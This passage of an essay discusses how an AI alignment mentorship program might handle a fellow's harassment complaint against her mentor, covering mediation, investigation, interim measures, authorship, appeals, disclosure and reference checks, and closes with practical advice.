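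In mediation, a neutral person helps two sides reach a voluntary agreement without deciding who is right about the facts. It can produce an apology, and Wise notes that workplace settlements may include letters of reference, which a fellow might value more than a finding against her mentor. Many people will not go through a formal process, so mediation may be their only option.

But the mentor's power over the fellow would affect the mediation too. If she needs his endorsement in week ten, she can hardly tell him in week six that his apology is inadequate. Howard Gadlin, a university ombudsman whom Wise quotes, observed that people accused of harassment often proposed to settle the matter by meeting the complainant alone. Gadlin worked on 110 harassment cases and held full mediation sessions in about a third of them. In many of the others, he went back and forth between the two sides, a method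 called shuttle mediation. Before full sessions, he met each person separately, often several times, because he worried that mediation could extend the harassment. He also encouraged each of them to bring an adviser.

Other writers Wise cites think a mediator should stop when the difference in power is too great, because trying to correct it would make the mediator an advocate for the weaker side. Most of this literature is American and dates from the 1990s. It also assumes the mediator is a trained outsider, while in EA "mediation" has often meant a community member helping two people talk.

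Another disadvantage of mediation is that staff may learn that a mentor behaves badly but be unable to use the information, if both sides have agreed to keep what they say confidential. Mediation is therefore a poor first step. It could be useful later, once someone else controls the fellow's endorsement and reference, if the fellow and mentor still have to share an office or finish a paper. Acas suggests it as one way to repair working relationships after an employer has not upheld a complaint.

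### Who investigates?

Most of the program's staff know the mentor, and its directors invited him. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What does "community health" mean?* lists the ties that should make a caseworker try to hand over a case: close friendship, a current or past relationship, a shared home, or personal funding from the accused. The partner's ties count too. For complaints about senior leaders or a major funder, the community health team asks the Centre's leaders or lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside second opinion.

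An alignment program that applied this list honestly might have nobody left to handle the complaint. It could hire an outside investigator, who would be more independent but would cost money and need time to learn how a research project works. A trained staff member from another program would understand the work but might also know the mentor. This case depends mostly on a few messages and one dinner, so a lawyer who has never met the mentor could probably finish in two weeks.

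The investigator should not also support the fellow or decide the penalty. *MRF Harassment Bullying Policy 2018* (2018), from the Mandela Rhodes Foundation, which runs scholarships, gives the jobs of coordinator, investigator, mediator and chair to different people and provides a substitute if the executive director is accused. A small program could manage with three people, one to support the fellow, one to investigate and one to decide. Wise did nearly all of this alone in the Cotton-Barratt case.

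Universities take months to complete such inquiries, but this fellow has five weeks. The following timetable is tight but possible if the program has chosen its investigator in advance.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Within three working days | The fellow's contact agrees protective measures with her |
| Week six | The mentor receives the allegations and replies; a new supervisor starts |
| Week seven | The investigator interviews witnesses and sends both sides a draft of the facts |
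| Week eight | The decision-maker gives both sides a decision with reasons |
| Week nine | Someone new hears any appeal |
| Week ten | The second assessor decides on the extension |

The first deadline matches the one PauseAI sets itself for following up on a concern. If the fellow had alleged an assault, the program might have to change the timetable to allow for a police investigation. Acas advises employers to encourage someone in her position to report a crime without pressing her, to support whatever she decides, and to check with the police before starting their own inquiry.

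### What changes while the inquiry is open?

The program has to act before it knows who is right. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is true, *B* the harm a measure prevents if it is true, and *C* the harm it does to the mentor if it is false. The measure is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose that giving the fellow another supervisor would prevent 10 units of harm if the complaint is true, and do 1 unit of harm to the mentor if it is false. The change is then justified if the probability that the complaint is true is above 1/11, or about 9%. If banning the mentor for two years would prevent 10 units of harm but do 10 units to an innocent mentor, the probability would have to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a program can change supervisors within a day and still wait for a finding before it bans anyone.

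The harder decision is whether to let him keep supervising the other two fellows. Suspending him would protect them if he has behaved similarly towards them, but they would also lose their mentor mid-project, and everyone in the cohort would notice. Acas recommends considering other options carefully before suspending someone. Here the research manager could attend his meetings with them for three weeks while the investigator asks both fellows about their own experience.

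The mentor should also have no contact with the fellow and stay away from her housing and from shared meals. If one of them must leave the shared office, he should. Acas warns that moving the person who complained can look like punishment for complaining, unless they asked to move.

### How can the fellow keep her project?

If a fellow's new supervisor comes from the mentor's company, she could keep her access to its unreleased models, but the supervisor may be the mentor's friend. Someone from elsewhere would be more independent, but she might lose that access and have to stop her experiments. The fellow should make this choice, because she knows how much the project depends on the models. The program could also pair an outside supervisor with a company engineer who has no say over whether her fellowship is extended.

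The mentor's silence about her drafts might be retaliation, but he might also have lost faith in the experiment. Under the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Procedures for Dispute Resolution*, a student's thesis committee hears both sides of a scientific dispute and decides it, while complaints of harassment go to other contacts. Imperial College London's *Activate Complaints Procedure* likewise sends ordinary mentoring problems to the coordinator and excludes harassment. A program could ask an outside researcher whether the experiment is sound while the investigator looks into the advances, so neither inquiry would have to wait for the other.

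To settle authorship, the program should save the drafts, code history and data in week five, and ask the fellow and mentor separately who contributed what. A researcher outside the project can then decide the order of names. The mentor keeps the credit he has earned even if the investigator finds against him, since leaving a real contributor off a paper would misrepresent the research. But the mentor should not be able to block publication by refusing to answer emails. If his company has to approve the paper, the program needs another contact there.

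A fellow who changes supervisors will lose time. Four weeks of bridging money would come to $6,400 plus housing, based on the winter 2027 MATS stipend spread over twelve weeks. To limit the risk of rewarding complaints, the program can pay only for time she has lost and offer the same terms to any fellow whose mentor leaves for another reason.

The second assessor should judge her work knowing that her supervision broke down in week five, but without seeing the mentor's opinion of it. Her new supervisor and research manager can write a reference together. It can explain, in words she has approved, that her supervisor changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of her work. If an employer phones her old mentor, he should pass the call to the program.

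The mentee should get all of this whether or not the investigator believes her. Otherwise she could lose her project by making a complaint she can't prove.

### What does the mentor get to see?

The investigator should give the mentor the dates, the messages and the substance of what the fellow says happened after the dinner, because he cannot defend himself against "concerns about his behaviour". He should then have several days to reply. He also needs someone to talk to, and Acas recommends offering the accused the same kind of support as the person who complained, including mental health support. It also recommends presuming neither guilt nor innocence.

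Some organisations share much less. EAAMO, a research network, shows reports only to its organisers, not to the people involved. That makes it safer to report, but the accused cannot correct mistakes in a report they never see. Wise illustrated the problem with a composite case, a man she called Steve. Several people had complained about him, and none would let her tell him who they were. She told him he could not attend CEA's events but could not explain why. She acknowledged that no court would work that way, and that hearing from the accused sometimes changed her view a lot.

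A program in the same position could quietly not invite a mentor back, but it should not record that he harassed someone until he has had a chance to respond to the complaint.

The fellow also needs to see the evidence. Frances Lorenz says the investigator in her appeal criticised CEA for not letting her read the document before its first decision. In the invented case, both sides can read each other's statements, with private details about third parties removed, and correct the facts in the draft before anyone makes a decision. Each can bring a companion. One of Lorenz's collaborators joined her calls with CEA and was shocked by how hard Lorenz had to push for help.

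### The decision

Employers usually decide whether the alleged misconduct more likely than not happened, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. Acas notes that when it is one person's word against another's, an employer may uphold the complaint if it hears both people and believes the complainant.

Suppose the mentor admits the two written invitations but denies the third. The fellow's housemate remembers her describing it the next morning. The mentor blames a conference deadline for the cancelled meetings, and his calendar shows he cancelled on his other fellows too, but he commented on one of their drafts in the same fortnight.

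The decision-maker can make three findings. The mentor broke the clause with his first invitation, which he admits. He probably made the third invitation too, so he kept asking after she had refused. There is not enough evidence to say whether he neglected her project because she refused. That part of her complaint fails, but she has not made a false report. PauseAI's policy likewise punishes only people who knowingly lie.

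The mentor may say that he meant no harm. Lorenz criticised CEA's staff for giving too much weight to her colleague's stated intentions. A mentor's intent could reasonably affect the penalty, but the clause forbids the invitation regardless of intent.

The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that work on open AI, has a scale of penalties that includes a temporary ban on contact with the people involved and a permanent ban for a pattern of violations. In this case a fair penalty might be to end the mentor's supervision of the fellow, bar him from the next two cohorts and require training before he returns. His other fellows could finish the program with him if they want to and if the research manager stays in the meetings. If the investigator had found only the first invitation, barring him from one cohort might be enough.

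Some people will argue against banning a mentor because his research is too valuable. Wise's 2022 account listed the shortage of talent among the difficult trade-offs in the team's work. A participant in the *Brainstorming* discussion objected that the value of someone's work should have no effect on the response to predatory behaviour. Another replied that it is hard to rule out any factor when the evidence is unclear. But when the evidence is unclear, the program should make a more cautious finding, however good the mentor's research is.

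Both sides should be able to appeal on the grounds that the procedure was unfair, that new evidence has appeared, or that the penalty is disproportionate. Lorenz's appeal led to a more serious finding, so if only the accused could have appealed, an error would have gone uncorrected. The person who hears the appeal must have had no part in the first decision, and the fellow should keep their new supervisor whatever the result.

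### What becomes public?

The program should not name the mentor publicly before a finding. Even afterwards, naming him could identify the fellow who complained, since he had only three fellows. In this case it seems enough to tell both sides the decision and the penalty, tell his other fellows what affects them, and include the complaint in a published count that covers several cohorts. Naming a mentor makes more sense when he is already publicly linked to the allegations or has told people that an inquiry cleared him. EV named Cotton-Barratt partly because his resignation was public. EV showed him and the Community Health team a draft of the announcement and made minor corrections, which is a good precaution for any program.

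During an inquiry, staff can ask both sides not to discuss it widely, while leaving them free to seek support from family, friends and advisers. Once it ends, the fellow should be free to describe what happened to her, as students at English universities already are. The law firm Ashurst expects a similar British rule for workers in 2027. Its exceptions are still to be settled, and fellows may not count as workers.

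### When the program is the problem

If the fellow does not trust the program, she could go to CEA's Community Health team. In *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell), the team's three liaisons invite people to discuss anything in the community that made them uncomfortable. They can advise her on her options or, with her permission, speak to the mentor. In Wise's experience, the two people involved usually agree on the basic facts but emphasise different ones. Wise sometimes carries messages between them, including apologies.

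The stronger responses Wise listed were keeping someone out of CEA's events, telling other groups about the problem and, very rarely, warning the public. She also published summaries of the team's 19 cases from around 2021. Two people were excluded from conferences, and in three cases she took no action. In another case, a person had committed a sexual assault years earlier, and the survivor did not want them removed from the community. Wise told the person that she would warn others if they crossed anyone's boundaries again.

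Outside the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) own spaces, the team mostly has to persuade. It cannot give a MATS fellow a new supervisor or require her mentor to hand over messages, and local group organisers make their own decisions. Even for EA Global, according to CEA, it advises on admissions but is not responsible for them. Wise sometimes recommended against people for roles such as community organising, but usually not for research. Mentoring combines research with power over newcomers, so a program that asks the team about a mentor should make clear that it is asking about both.

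A fellow might also worry about what funders will hear. A forum user quoted a 2021 email in which Wise warned that funders asked for her impressions of people, which made it hard to keep complaints separate from what she told funders. A later note, apparently by Wise, adds that she could not remember this ever happening and should develop a clearer policy. A fellow can now ask about this under the 2024 confidentiality policy before naming anyone.

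### Should the program warn others?

A mentor found to have committed misconduct may later apply to another program that has not heard about the finding. A warning could protect that program's fellows. But the finding might be wrong, the fellow who complained might not want strangers to know about her case, and the mentor might sue for defamation. British and American law generally gives some protection to honest references, but a program would need a lawyer's advice on how much it could share.

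Warnings also change as people pass them on. A grantmaker once told Wise it had heard vague reports of misconduct. She traced the source and found that the concern was more minor than it had sounded. She then told the grantmaker the details, with permission.

Repetition can make a vague story look better supported than it is. Suppose 5% of mentors have harassed a fellow, and a vague report is ten times as likely to circulate about one of them as about an innocent mentor. One report raises the chance that the mentor harassed someone from 5% to about 34%, and three independent reports would raise it to about 98%. But if three programs are repeating one fellow's account, the chance is still about 34%. By the earlier formula, if a wrong warning does three times as much harm as a correct one prevents, a program should be more than 75% sure before it sends one.

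The easiest option is a reference check, in which the new program asks the mentor's old one whether it would invite him back and, if not, whether it made a finding against him. EV's boards began to consult the Community Health team before appointing new board members, and to do fuller background checks. A reference check only works if the old program will answer. If it praises some mentors and refuses to discuss others, people will take its silence as an accusation.

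A program can avoid this by asking all mentors for consent at sign-up, before it has anyone particular in mind. World Learning (2023), which runs international exchanges, tells staff in advance that it may give prospective employers the reasons for a dismissal if they ask, where the law allows. Mentors could similarly agree to let the program tell other programs about any finding against them, along with the penalty and their reply. The agreement should also cover mentors who leave during an inquiry, as Washington state's rules do for university job applicants. Five years might be a reasonable limit on sharing most findings.

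Consent would not help with complaints too uncertain to support a finding. A shared independent body could hold those and notice if a second program reported the same mentor, much like an information escrow. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Our Third-Party Whistleblower Policy* offers a partial model. Only one senior staff member can read the submitted forms, and the people who submit them have a say throughout in how the organisation handles their information. Several programs could pay a law firm to do the same job. But in a field this small, a mistake by one central body could shut a mentor out of every program, so mentors would need a way to see and challenge any entry that a program relies on.

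Programs should begin by getting mentors' consent at sign-up, because this takes little effort and mentors know the terms before they join. They should share findings but not rumours, and leave out anything that identifies the fellow unless she agrees. Programs can wait to set up a shared body until a few of them have shown that they can investigate complaints fairly. Until then, a program that cannot reach a finding can still decide for itself whether to invite the mentor back.

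### Practical advice

For a fellow who is unsure whether to report:

- Write down dates, times, what happened and who was there. Keep copies of messages outside work accounts if the rules allow it. Acas' *If you've been sexually harassed at work* warns that secret recordings can cause legal problems.
- Ask what a staff member would have to pass on before you name anyone. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health and Special Projects* update also offers live text chats from an anonymous email address.
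- You can ask for a second assessor for your extension without making a complaint.
- You don't have to report. But check legal deadlines early, because Acas gives the usual limit for a British employment tribunal as three months minus a day.

For a colleague who hears of a problem:

- Ask what she wants to happen, and don't confront the mentor for her.
- Don't promise to keep a secret if your job requires you to pass it on.
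- Note what you saw yourself separately from what she told you.
- Offer to go with her to meetings. If you witnessed something and want to report it, tell her first.

For a mentor who wants to avoid causing one:

- Don't ask out a fellow you supervise, even if you think she would say yes. Harvard Medical School calls such relationships "fundamentally asymmetric" and a possible abuse of authority.
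- If your feelings are affecting how you treat her, ask the program to find her another supervisor. You don't need to tell her why.
- Tell every fellow in the first week who else could supervise them or write them a reference.
- When you cancel a meeting or stop supporting an experiment, give the reason in writing at the time.
- If someone complains about you, keep your messages and answer the investigator. Don't contact her or ask a friend to do it.
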